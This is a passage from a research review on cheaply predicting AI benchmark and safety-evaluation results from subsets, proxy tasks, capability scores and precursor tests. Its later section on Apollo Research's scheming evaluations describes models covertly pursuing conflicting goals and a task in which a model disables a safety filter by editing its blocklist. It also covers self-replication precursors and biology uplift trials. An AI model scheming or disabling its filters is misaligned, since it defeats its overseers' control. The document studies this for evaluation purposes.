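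Errors in the item parameters are a likely cause. After setting 10 models aside, the researchers had only 19 from which to estimate two parameters for each of 11,435 questions. Some questions will have separated those 19 models well by luck, and a method that selects the most discriminating items will tend to pick them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* measured this effect by fitting the same items on each half of its models. With an ordinary fit, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 38% of that discrimination in the other half on HarmBench, and 28% on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. Adding assumptions that pull extreme values towards typical ones raised the figures to 76% and 68%. Spagliardi and colleagues also used such assumptions, but they had far fewer models on SafetyBench.

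Narrow coverage may also have hurt adaptive testing on SafetyBench, which has seven categories of safety question. The most discriminating items may come disproportionately from a few categories, while a random sample covers them all. Random items scored with the same fitted parameters still reached 0.97, which suggests that the problem was the choice of items and not the scoring. A variant required to choose evenly from four difficulty bands also did better than adaptive testing, with 0.84 against 0.70 at 68 items. Having too few calibration models can't fully explain the result, because WMDP-Bio also had 19 and adaptive testing did slightly better there.

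The study measured only how well the probes preserved the ranking of the models. It doesn't show how accurately six prompts would predict a model's AIR-Bench score or whether the model is above some limit. The paper lists two other limitations. The study reduced graded judgements of severity to "safe" or "unsafe", and it tested single responses, not agents.

### Safety as more than one trait

The formula gives each model a single θ, which makes sense if the benchmark measures a single trait. Spagliardi and colleagues doubt that safety is one, since a model may reliably refuse direct harmful requests and still be easy to manipulate in other ways.

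*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested the assumption on eight benchmarks and up to 192 models. One underlying trait accounted for 47% of the variation in models' levels on the benchmarks, and three traits together accounted for 77%. The authors call these traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but they are confident only that there are at least two.

OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, was the hardest benchmark to combine with the others. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, tended to do badly on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. The three results therefore partly cancel out when averaged into one safety score. Using 25 adaptively chosen items, the researchers could recover the order of models on that average with a rank correlation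 of 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that refusing raised the score on all three benchmarks, the correlation rose to 0.96.

Reversing it in the average of all eight benchmarks raised the rank correlation for 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger improvement than any method of choosing items achieved. But the reversed score measures strictness and gives a model credit for refusing harmless requests, which few developers would want. It seems better to predict the two results separately and decide afterwards how to weigh them.

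Within single benchmarks, careful selection helped when the probe was very short. About ten adaptively chosen items estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The HarmBench result is more favourable to adaptive testing than the result in the table above. The study used about twice as many calibration models for HarmBench and judged success mainly by error in the estimated score. Either difference might explain the more favourable result.

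### Simpler methods and fewer calibration models

Item response theory may be more complex than the problem requires. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) choose questions whose results are strongly related to the total score but only weakly related to one another. They then predict the total with ridge regression, a form of ordinary regression that keeps the weights small, which they extend to use combinations of questions as well. With 30 calibration models and 5% of the questions, this beat earlier methods, including some based on item response theory, on ability benchmarks. However, they compared it only with methods that choose a fixed set of questions, not with adaptive testing. Their selection method also worked poorly with very few calibration models.

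A new safety evaluation is likely to have very few calibration models. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods using only ten. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 50 random questions gave a rank correlation of 0.917, compared with 0.896 for a method based on item response theory and 0.840 for Anchor Points. The average error was 14.4 points for Anchor Points and 3.7 for random choice. The paper's own method did best, at 0.938, but it needs the calibration models' internal activations, which outsiders can't get for most commercial models. For a new evaluation with little past data, a random sample is a sensible default.

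### Agent tasks of middling difficulty

Agent benchmarks often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and each can take many steps. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, which requires no statistical fitting. This is a rough way to choose the most informative tasks. If all tasks have the same discrimination, a task's information depends only on P(1 − P), where P is its pass rate. That value is 0.25 when P is 50% and still 0.21 when P is 30% or 70%.

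The study applied the rule to eight benchmarks. The rank correlations below compare agents' rankings on the kept tasks with their rankings on the full benchmark. One column covers agents built on a scaffold that no calibration agent used, and the other covers those that arrived after the calibration agents.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Kept | Reduction | New scaffold | Later agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
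| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 56% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 50% | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| SWE-bench Verified (50-task version) | 50 | 21 | 58% | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| USACO | 307 | 93 | 70% | – | 0.95 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 28 | 44% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CoreBench Hard | 45 | 15 | 67% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 68% | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The eighth benchmark, SciCode, had only 4 of its 65 tasks in the 30–70% band, too few for the rule to work.

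On Terminal-Bench, random sets of the same size did as well as the rule on average. On CoreBench Hard, they averaged 0.78 across all the tests, compared with 0.90 for the rule. On Online Mind2Web, one random set scored only 0.54. Choosing the hardest tasks was much worse than choosing at random, because almost every agent failed them and a few lucky successes determined the ranking. This is a problem for safety testing, where the hardest tasks may be the ones that would reveal a new dangerous ability.

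The gap described earlier between ranking agents and predicting their scores was larger still on some benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, R² fell below zero for agents on a new scaffold, while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. The study explains the gap with a simple equation:

full score ≈ α × probe score + β.

The predictor learns α and β from past agents. If a new scaffold helps mainly with tasks that the probe leaves out, full scores rise while probe scores hardly change, so the old α and β give predictions that are too low. Changes in α and β don't affect the ranking of agents on the new scaffold, though, as long as α remains positive and every agent gains about the same amount.

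Ndzomga therefore recommends using the reduced set only to report rankings, and considers the method unsuitable for claims about absolute capability. A ranking could still help a developer judge whether a new model crosses a danger threshold if the developer has full results for some of the other models, since it would show which of them the new model ranks closest to.

The reduction in work is also modest for a probe. Running 30–56% of the tasks means a two-week evaluation would still take days. The method also needs past results. Ndzomga suggests first running five to ten agents on the full benchmark, or about fifteen for stable results.

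In *Beyond Outcomes*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) aim for much shorter probes. They estimate that one pass through APEX-Agents, a set of 480 professional tasks, costs about $10,900 with Claude Opus 4.8. Their method selects 20 tasks using both the results and records of how agents worked, such as how many steps they took, how often their tools failed and whether they checked their work. It can therefore distinguish between two agents that fail the same task in different ways. On APEX-Agents and BFCL, a benchmark of 800 tool-use tasks, the method's average error was 14.5–28.2% lower than the strongest competitors'. Passes and failures still provided most of the information about scores.

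### Stopping a run early

Another way to shorten an evaluation is to start every task but stop some of them early. This resembles the earlier use of partial runs in place of separate landmarkers. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fixed a software bug in 45 steps. It made its only change to the code at step 23 and spent the rest of the run testing. Someone who knew the correct fix could have stopped watching at step 23.

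The EarlyEval system uses two classifiers trained on more than 21,000 completed runs, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. After each step, both make a prediction based on the agent's run so far, including its edits, errors, test results and repeated actions. If either classifier's confidence is high enough, EarlyEval stops the run and records the predicted result. The tests used agents left out of the training data. For Terminal-Bench, one test also excluded every training run that used the same model as the test agent, and a separate test excluded every run that used the same scaffold.

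| Benchmark | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in pass rate (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 26% | 33% | 1.1 | 0.991 |
| Terminal-Bench, new model | 25% | 43% | 2.1 | 0.959 |
| Terminal-Bench, new scaffold | 18% | 29% | 2.0 | 0.994 |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 23% | 44% | 0.9 | 0.994 |

The rank correlations for Terminal-Bench and Toolathlon come from the failure classifier alone, because the success classifier was reliable only on SWE-bench Verified. A lower confidence threshold saves more steps. On SWE-bench Verified, it cut steps by 63%, but the average error in the pass rate rose to 4.1 points.

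These errors are small for someone comparing coding agents, but they tend to understate what agents can do, which is a problem for safety evaluations. On Terminal-Bench with new models, about one in ten of the runs that EarlyEval stopped as failures would have succeeded. Using the failure classifier alone lowered pass rates by 2.0 points on average, and by 3.6 and 4.6 points for two of the three strongest agents. In a test of a dangerous ability, one success in ten attempts may matter a great deal, and any wrongly stopped run could have been that success. Shi and colleagues intend the method for comparisons during development and recommend complete runs for final scores.

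### Evaluations that are hard to sample

A subset probe needs a target evaluation that several models have already completed. Without earlier results, a developer can still draw a random sample, but can't tell which items are informative or which runs are likely to fail. Even with earlier results, researchers usually drop items on which all the calibration models got the same result, including any that a future model might be the first to fail. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no calibration model has solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so these items can't distinguish between stronger models until someone refits the parameters.

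Even a perfect subset probe predicts only the score on the benchmark it came from. As *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes, reproducing a benchmark with fewer items doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

The target must also divide into parts that testers can run separately. Item response theory assumes that, for a model at a given ability level, passing one item doesn't change the chance of passing another. This is reasonable for a list of unrelated prompts but fails for the steps of a long task such as AISI's 32-step network attack, where a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps. Testers could complete the early steps themselves and start the model halfway through, but success from there wouldn't show that the model could have reached that point alone.

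## Probes made of different, cheaper tasks

When a target evaluation can't be shortened, a developer can try a proxy probe. Its tasks don't have to resemble the target's, as long as models that did well on the probe have usually done well on the target.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs*, used such proxy tasks to predict the later tool-use performance of language models that were still too weak to test directly. They looked for existing benchmarks whose results correlated with tool-use performance across many models, then kept those that gave consistent results across several small models.

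In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) predicted results on four agent benchmarks from short questions drawn from 19 existing benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, planning, following instructions and understanding images. On 16 of the 19, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one question costs less than two cents. A task in SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must fix a reported bug in real software, costs about $1.19, or roughly $600 for all 500 tasks.

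### How PACE chooses 100 questions

Song and colleagues started with the results of 14 models on about 44,000 questions and on the four agent benchmarks. For each target, PACE works as follows:

1. It measures each question's *relevance*, the rank correlation between models' scores on that question and their scores on the target. It ignores the sign, so a question that weaker agents tend to pass and stronger ones to fail also counts as relevant.
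2. It measures each question's *leverage*. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking down a table of numbers, finds a few patterns that account for most of the table of models and questions. Each question has a weight in each pattern, and its leverage is the sum of the squares of those weights.
3. It picks some questions by relevance alone and others by relevance multiplied by leverage, until it has 100.
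4. It fits a regression to each of these two groups and takes a weighted average of the two predictions.

With 100 questions and so few models, an ordinary regression could easily fit chance patterns. PACE reduces this risk by fitting the regression to the main patterns in the answers and keeping the weights small. It also resamples the target's tasks many times to account for noise in the target's score.

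To test the method, Song and colleagues held out each of the 14 models in turn and chose the questions again using only the other 13. They also tuned a few settings, such as the weight given to each prediction, by held-out validation. If they used the same 14 tests for tuning, the results will look slightly too good.

| Target | What the agent does | Mean absolute error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
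|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions using the web and other tools | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes reported bugs | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes bugs whose reports include images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | Writes tests that expose reported bugs | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

Predicting equally well from a random sample of the target's own tasks would have cost about 100 times as much. That is a large saving for a developer who wants a rough ranking of ordinary models on these benchmarks.

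The figures for single targets are imprecise, though. Song and colleagues give no error bars, but with 14 models, the 95% interval for a rank correlation of 0.67 is roughly 0.2 to 0.9 by the usual approximation. Probes of 25 questions had a slightly higher average rank correlation (0.83) than probes of 100, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

### Small errors on bunched scores

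PACE had its smallest error on SWE-bench Verified but ranked the models least accurately there. As with the refusal rates in the earlier example, this can happen when the models' scores are close together. If the scores ranged evenly from 70 to 78, guessing 74 for every model would give an average error of only 2 points but would not rank them.

Song and colleagues don't report the error from always guessing the average, but their results with Lasso, a form of regression that chooses the questions and their weights together, allow a rough estimate. On SWE-bench Verified, Lasso's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the true scores but were off by just 2.8 points. Predictions that rank the scores so poorly are unlikely to be much more accurate than a constant guess, so guessing the average would probably have been off by about 3 points. PACE was off by 2.1 points, which is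 perhaps a point better.

The other targets give stronger evidence for PACE. At its heaviest penalty, Lasso had a rank correlation of 0.00, so it seems to have made the same prediction for every model. At that penalty, its average error over the four targets was 7.5 points, about twice PACE's.

Some of the poor ranking on SWE-bench Verified may also come from the benchmark itself. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, collected published scores for 34 models and found that the top five on this benchmark were within 1.3 points of one another. A score near 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the order of models this close depends partly on which tasks the benchmark includes, and no probe could reliably predict that part.

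### Visual puzzles as a predictor of coding

Surprisingly, 63 of the 100 questions that PACE selected for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks contain only text, came from two visual benchmarks. VisualWebBench, which tests whether a model can find information in images of web pages, supplied 34, and VisualPuzzles supplied 29. Only seven questions tested writing code. For SWE-bench Multimodal, whose bug reports include images, PACE selected only 25 visual questions.

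Song and colleagues think this is because visual questions still separate the best models, while most models can already answer the coding questions. The choice of models may also have contributed. Some of the 14, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, accept only text. If they failed all the visual questions, those questions would partly measure whether a model accepts images. Most of the models in this group that accept images come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which also make strong coding agents.

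Should anyone trust a probe that has so little in common with its target?

The argument for trusting such a probe is that its results only need to correlate with the results it predicts. That correlation is likely because a developer with more compute, better data and better training methods tends to produce a model that is better at both puzzles and coding. A hard visual question may be a better sign of those advantages than an easy coding question. On this view, a probe should be judged by its accuracy on held-out models, whatever its questions are about.

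One objection to these probes is that they predict the target only while developers keep improving both abilities together. If a developer trains a model further on software tasks alone, and its coding improves but its answers to visual puzzles stay the same, the predicted coding score won't change either. Adding vision to a text-only model could raise the predicted score without improving the model's coding. With 44,000 candidate questions and 14 models, some questions will also match the target by chance.

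Some models depart from the general pattern. In Amin's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13 points lower on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, than its coding score would predict. Such exceptions are a serious objection to using these probes for safety, as in the earlier case of an average model that is unusually good at breaking into networks.

It seems reasonable to use such a probe to rank similarly trained models, but not to rely on it for a model with unusual training. Researchers could test the objection by training a model further on the target ability alone and checking whether the predicted score rises. Song and colleagues don't report such a test.

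### A short test of adaptability

Brown, Du Toit and colleagues (2025), in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, proposed that an agent needs qualities such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability to complete long tasks. They used this theory to design their probes instead of searching a large pool of questions, and wrote programs that generate simple tasks to test each quality.

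The adaptability task, based on developmental psychology, had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench. A Pearson correlation equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Three other probes had correlations above 0.8. One probe took only about ten steps and still correlated strongly with many evaluations that take hundreds.

Brown and colleagues call these results preliminary. Their predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars, and a wide enough range will contain the right score even if the probe is poor. The correlation of 0.95 is also the highest of several, so it is more likely to be partly due to luck. Its precision depends heavily on the number of models. The 95% interval would be about 0.74 to 0.99 with eight models and about 0.90 to 0.98 with 30.

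Still, this probe seems more likely to keep working than visual puzzles do. If long tasks require adaptability, training that makes an agent better at them should often improve its probe result too. The correlation alone can't establish this, because stronger models might do better on both.

### Loss and expert solutions

Developers already have an even cheaper probe in a model's pretraining *loss*. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, and its loss measures how badly it does this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

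Figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, show how much this can matter. The table compares the loss of four OpenAI models with a capability index from Anthropic. The index is a *general capability score*, one number that summarises a model's results on many ability benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
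| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored below o1 and o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly equal losses, with index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) makes loss more specific to the target task. The method gives the model an expert's written solution and measures how well it predicts each token, so the model doesn't have to solve the task. Suppose the next word in the solution is "divide", and the model gives it a probability of 20%, making it the third most likely word. That counts as a success if the measure is whether the word is in the model's top five, but a failure if the word has to come first.

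Patel and colleagues use ten measures of this kind and average each one in eight ways, for example by giving rare tokens more weight. This produces 80 proxy metrics from a single reading of the solution.

The method was tested on 18 models and six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. A ranking rule was fitted on four benchmarks using 60% of the models, then used to rank all 18 models on the other two. The average rank correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. A single proxy metric reached 0.54, and a combination of three reached 0.78. Because most of the models had been used in fitting the rule, this was mainly a test on new benchmarks, not new models.

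The method could be especially useful for abilities that models don't have yet. Pass rates can't distinguish between models that all score zero, but a model that can't solve a task may still give high probabilities to the right steps when it reads them. Another experiment used the first 80,000 training steps of one model to predict its accuracy on ten easier benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. The proxy metrics had an average error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for those from the amount of training. But they gave the best prediction on only five of the ten benchmarks.

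To apply this to a dangerous ability, a developer would need expert solutions, such as a full record of a successful network attack. Patel (2026), in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, argues that a handful of solutions will always be easier to get than the full test environment, but Patel and colleagues haven't tested the method on agent tasks. An agent has to recover from its own mistakes, and how well a model follows someone else's successful attack may reveal little about whether it can do this. A model trained on the expert's other writing might also do too well because it has learned the expert's style.

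### Forecasting through a general capability score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used general capability scores to forecast how well future agents would do. Their method has two steps:

general score = *c* × release date + *d*

target score = σ(*e* × general score + *f*)

The first equation is a straight line through the best models at each date. The second is fitted to all the models and uses the same S-shaped function as item response theory, because percentages level off near 0 and 100.

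They tried two general scores, PC-1 and Elo. PC-1 is a weighted combination of benchmark results, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It serves the same purpose as PC-1, though it isn't a summary of benchmarks.

To check the method, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date and repeatedly used earlier models to predict the scores of later ones on six benchmarks. The table gives the root mean square error in points for the best models of each period. This measure resembles the mean absolute error but gives large errors more weight.

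| Starting from | Directly to the target | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

The extra step improved predictions made from the release date. It also improved predictions made from compute when it used PC-1, but made them much worse when it used Elo. All these error estimates are uncertain because there were few leading models in each period.

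Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo to forecast three agent benchmarks for January 2026. For SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 54% with their own simple scaffold and 87% with the best available. The corresponding forecasts for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, were 55% and 66%. For RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, they predicted a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

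The 87% forecast is the easiest to check, because developers routinely publish their best SWE-bench Verified scores. The highest score in Amin's collection, which runs to March 2026, was about 81%, so the forecast was about 6 points too high. That is a respectable result for a forecast made almost a year ahead, and the error is smaller than the method's typical 9.5 points in the earlier tests. Pimpale and colleagues had expected the forecast to be too low, if anything, because their method ignored gains from letting models reason for longer. This is only one forecast on one benchmark, so it is weak evidence for or against the method.

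The 54% forecast is harder to judge because it assumes a particular scaffold and a limit of 50 messages per run, and such choices strongly affect scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with this simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits. A general capability score for the model alone can't predict differences caused by the software around it.

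### What a probe has to beat

A developer with a new model can measure its general capability score directly instead of estimating it from a release date, and will often have done so already for other reasons. That leaves only the second step, predicting the target from the general score. When Pimpale and colleagues tested that step separately, predictions from PC-1 had an error of 6.8 points, even though they calculated PC-1 without the target benchmark.

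A new probe should therefore predict the target better than the general score does. A high correlation with the target isn't enough, because the probe may just be another measure of general capability. The *partial correlation* measures what remains of the link between probe and target after removing the part that general capability explains:

partial correlation = (r_pt − r_pg × r_tg) / √((1 − r_pg²)(1 − r_tg²))

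Here *r* is the ordinary correlation between two results, and *p*, *t* and *g* stand for the probe, the target and the general score. Take two invented probes that correlate equally well with the target:

| | Correlation with target | Correlation with general score | Correlation between target and general score | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Probe B | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

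Probe A adds almost nothing to what the developer already knows, while Probe B adds a lot. To measure what a probe adds, researchers should fit one predictor on the general score alone and another on the general score plus the probe, then compare their errors on held-out models. Neither Song and colleagues nor Patel and colleagues report this comparison.

PACE might not pass this test on SWE-bench Verified. Across Amin's 34 models, scores on GPQA Diamond, a single science benchmark, correlated with SWE-bench Verified scores at 0.72. In a smaller set of 23 models with better-verified data, the correlation was 0.65. PACE's predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.61. The comparison is unfair to PACE, which had to predict held-out models and probably had a narrower range of scores to work with. But if one existing benchmark does this well, a general score built from many could well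 do better.

A probe is most likely to improve predictions where long tasks require more than general ability. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives agents 69 software tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own earlier code. The nine frontier models tested often passed individual steps but rarely completed a whole task. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

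Small differences in per-step reliability also grow over a long task. If each of ten steps succeeds independently 90% of the time, the agent completes the task 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time. A probe that measured this reliability, or tested whether an agent checks its work properly, might therefore predict differences that don't show up in a general score. But the reliability measurement would have to be precise, because an error of a few points per step becomes a large error in the final prediction.

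All the targets in these studies measure ability. Cybench comes closest to a safety evaluation, since hacking can be dangerous. None of the studies tried to predict how a model behaves, such as whether it deceives its users. A general capability score may not be enough even for the abilities that matter most to safety. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to track overall capability alongside separate measures of how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

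## Precursor tests for dangerous abilities

If no model has a particular dangerous ability yet, past results can't show which probe would give warning of it. Evaluators have to reason instead about what the ability would require, and test for part of it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks such precursors, and several developers' safety policies rely on tests for them as an early warning.

### The necessary-component argument

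The case for a precursor test has three premises:

1. The dangerous ability requires some component, C.
2. The test detects C whenever a model has it.
3. Models acquire C before they acquire the dangerous ability.

If the first two premises hold, a model that fails the test lacks C and therefore lacks the dangerous ability. If the third also holds, some model will pass the test before any model is dangerous, which makes the test useful as a warning. A model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since C may be only one of several things the dangerous ability requires.

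Suppose the dangerous ability is taking over a company's network, C is the ability to find flaws in software, and the test consists of ten unfamiliar programs with hidden flaws.

- Premise 1 fails if a model can get into the network another way, for instance by tricking an employee into giving up a password. The model fails the test and takes over the network anyway, which is a miss.
- Premise 2 fails if a model can find flaws but the test doesn't bring this out, perhaps because the token limit is too low. This also produces a miss.
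- Premise 3 fails if one new model acquires both abilities at once. Models that fail the test are still safe, but the first pass arrives together with the danger.

A component can also appear too early to be useful. AISI tests whether models have the skills to copy themselves onto other computers. The best models of 2025 were good at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep running there. A test of the early stages gives plenty of notice, but it can't rule out the danger once every model passes. A test of the later stages can rule it out for longer, but leaves less time to prepare after a model first passes.

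No real test detects a component every time, and the reassurance from a failed test depends heavily on how often it does. Suppose that 30% of new models have C and a third of those are dangerous, so that 10% of all new models are dangerous. If the test detects C in 90% of the models that have it, a model that fails still has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous. If the test detects C only half the time, the chance is 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%. (Both figures assume that the test overlooks C equally often in dangerous and harmless models.)

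### A back-test on scheming

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, has checked some of its own precursor tests against later results. In May 2024, it built tests of two abilities that it thought a model needed for *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with those of the model's developers or users. The abilities were reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what other people know (often called theory of mind). It used the tests to assess OpenAI's GPT-4o. In December 2024, it published tests of scheming itself, in which a model receives a goal and then discovers that its developers or users want something else.

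Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two sets of tests. Apollo ran 22 models 100 times on each evaluation, using a simple scaffold with the necessary tools. Every task had easy, medium and hard versions, with more hints in the easier ones. In one theory-of-mind task, the model has to order supplies for the user's gender reveal party. It learns the baby's sex from a doctor's email and has to keep the user from finding out, including by deleting emails that would reveal it. The easy version includes an instruction to delete all traces, while the hard version includes only a request that the result be a surprise.

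Across 22 models, general capability scores had a correlation of 0.816 with precursor test scores (95% interval roughly 0.60 to 0.92) and 0.412 with scheming test scores (roughly −0.01 to 0.71). Only the first correlation was statistically significant. The precursor tests therefore seem to have largely measured general capability, while scheming scores seem to have depended more on other things, probably including each model's tendency to scheme.

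That difference limits how well the precursor tests could predict scheming. If precursor scores carried no information about scheming beyond general capability, their correlation with scheming scores would be about 0.816 × 0.412 = 0.34, an R² of 0.11. Apollo Research fitted a straight line to predict scheming scores from precursor scores, and its R² was also low. The fit was better between the easy versions of the two kinds of test than between the medium or hard versions. But testers in 2024 couldn't have known which version to trust, so their predictions would have been even worse.

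A developer may care more about whether a low precursor score rules out a high scheming score than about the exact scores. To test this, Apollo Research tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each difficulty level, combining ten precursor thresholds with ten scheming thresholds. A miss is a model that scores below the precursor threshold but above the scheming threshold. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.1, for example, a model that scores 0.2 on the precursor tests and 0.4 on the scheming tests is a miss. Some pairs produced few misses, but often because the scheming threshold was so high (0.85 in one example) that misses were very unlikely whatever the precursor scores.

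Many pairs with equal thresholds produced misses, which could not happen if every model scored at least as well on the precursor tests as on scheming. Many pairs with a higher threshold for the precursor tests also produced misses. Apollo Research considered the rates of misses and false alarms unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

### How one unexpected step can hide an ability

The hard precursor tests were either unhelpful or misleading as predictors, and the task "Turn off safety filter" illustrates why. The model has to write an email containing a word that a filter blocks. To succeed, it must notice the block and remove the word from the filter's list. In the easy version, the model is told that a filter exists, that it will have to disable the filter, and which file contains the list. In the medium version, it gets a suggestion to try out the phrase and look for clues. In the hard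 version, it gets no hint.

Without a hint, the model has to realise that a filter is changing its output. This kind of change almost never happens in normal use, and even very capable models often don't check for it, so they score zero. Many of them might be able to reason about the filter if they knew about it. In those cases, Premise 2 fails, because the test misses an ability the model has.

This seems to have been a general problem with the hard versions. Between the easy and medium versions, 75.9% of precursor tasks had the expected order of scores and only 8.3% had the reverse. Ties were much more common between medium and hard, because many models scored zero on both.

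Models also got more help in the hard scheming tests than in the hard precursor tests. In one hard scheming test, the instructions still told the model to reason aloud, pursue its goal at all costs and repeat the goal at every step. So a model could fail the hard precursor test and still pass the hard scheming test, even if scheming requires self-reasoning. Precursor scores were mostly higher than scheming scores on the easy and medium versions, as they should be if the precursor comes first, but not on the hard versions.

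Hints can help show which premise has failed. If a model fails a precursor test without a hint but passes with one, it probably has the component, and the test failed to detect it. If the model fails even with generous hints and still schemes, scheming may not require the component.

### When to test the target directly

The back-test is limited evidence. Apollo Research published it as a research note, with less rigorous analysis than it would expect of a paper, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from a small group of tests. It has since described flaws in both sets of tests. Precursor tests can predict much better than they did in this back-test, as Brown and colleagues found with their adaptability test, though its target was an ordinary skill that many models already have.

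Apollo Research sensibly recommends testing the ability of interest directly, and trying to build a direct test before settling for a precursor, but acknowledges that this isn't always possible. If every model scores zero on a direct test, the scores can't be used to predict when that will change. One compromise is to make the direct test easier, by giving hints or completing some of the steps, so that scores start to rise before any model can do the whole task unaided.

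For other dangers, a direct test would be unethical. Researchers can't, for example, ask volunteers to make a biological weapon to see how much a model helps them.

### Biology knowledge as a precursor

A model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon would presumably need to know a lot of biology. Developers therefore give models written biology tests, which are quick to run. According to METR's (2026) account of lessons from a laboratory trial, companies could until recently help rule out the risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on these tests.

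By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Models now beat experts on most tests of this kind, so the results can no longer rule out dangerous abilities. High scores don't prove that a model has those abilities either, because it may know the answers without being much help to a beginner.

Measuring that help requires an experiment with people. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend measuring *uplift*, the gain in what people can do with a model over what they can do with ordinary tools, as a ratio:

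U = performance with the model / performance without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If nobody succeeds without the model and some people succeed with it, the ratio is infinite, which is taken as a sign that the model has given people a new ability.

Two studies published in February 2026 measured uplift for novices, one on written and computer tasks and the other in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between using several leading models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on coding tasks under one of these two conditions.

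In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in summer 2025. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers chose the models for their high scores on biology tests and used versions without safety filters. The five tasks modelled the procedure for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

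| Study | Task | Internet only | With models | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Virology Capabilities Test (written) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | All eight sets of problems | about 5% | about 17% | 3.4 |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
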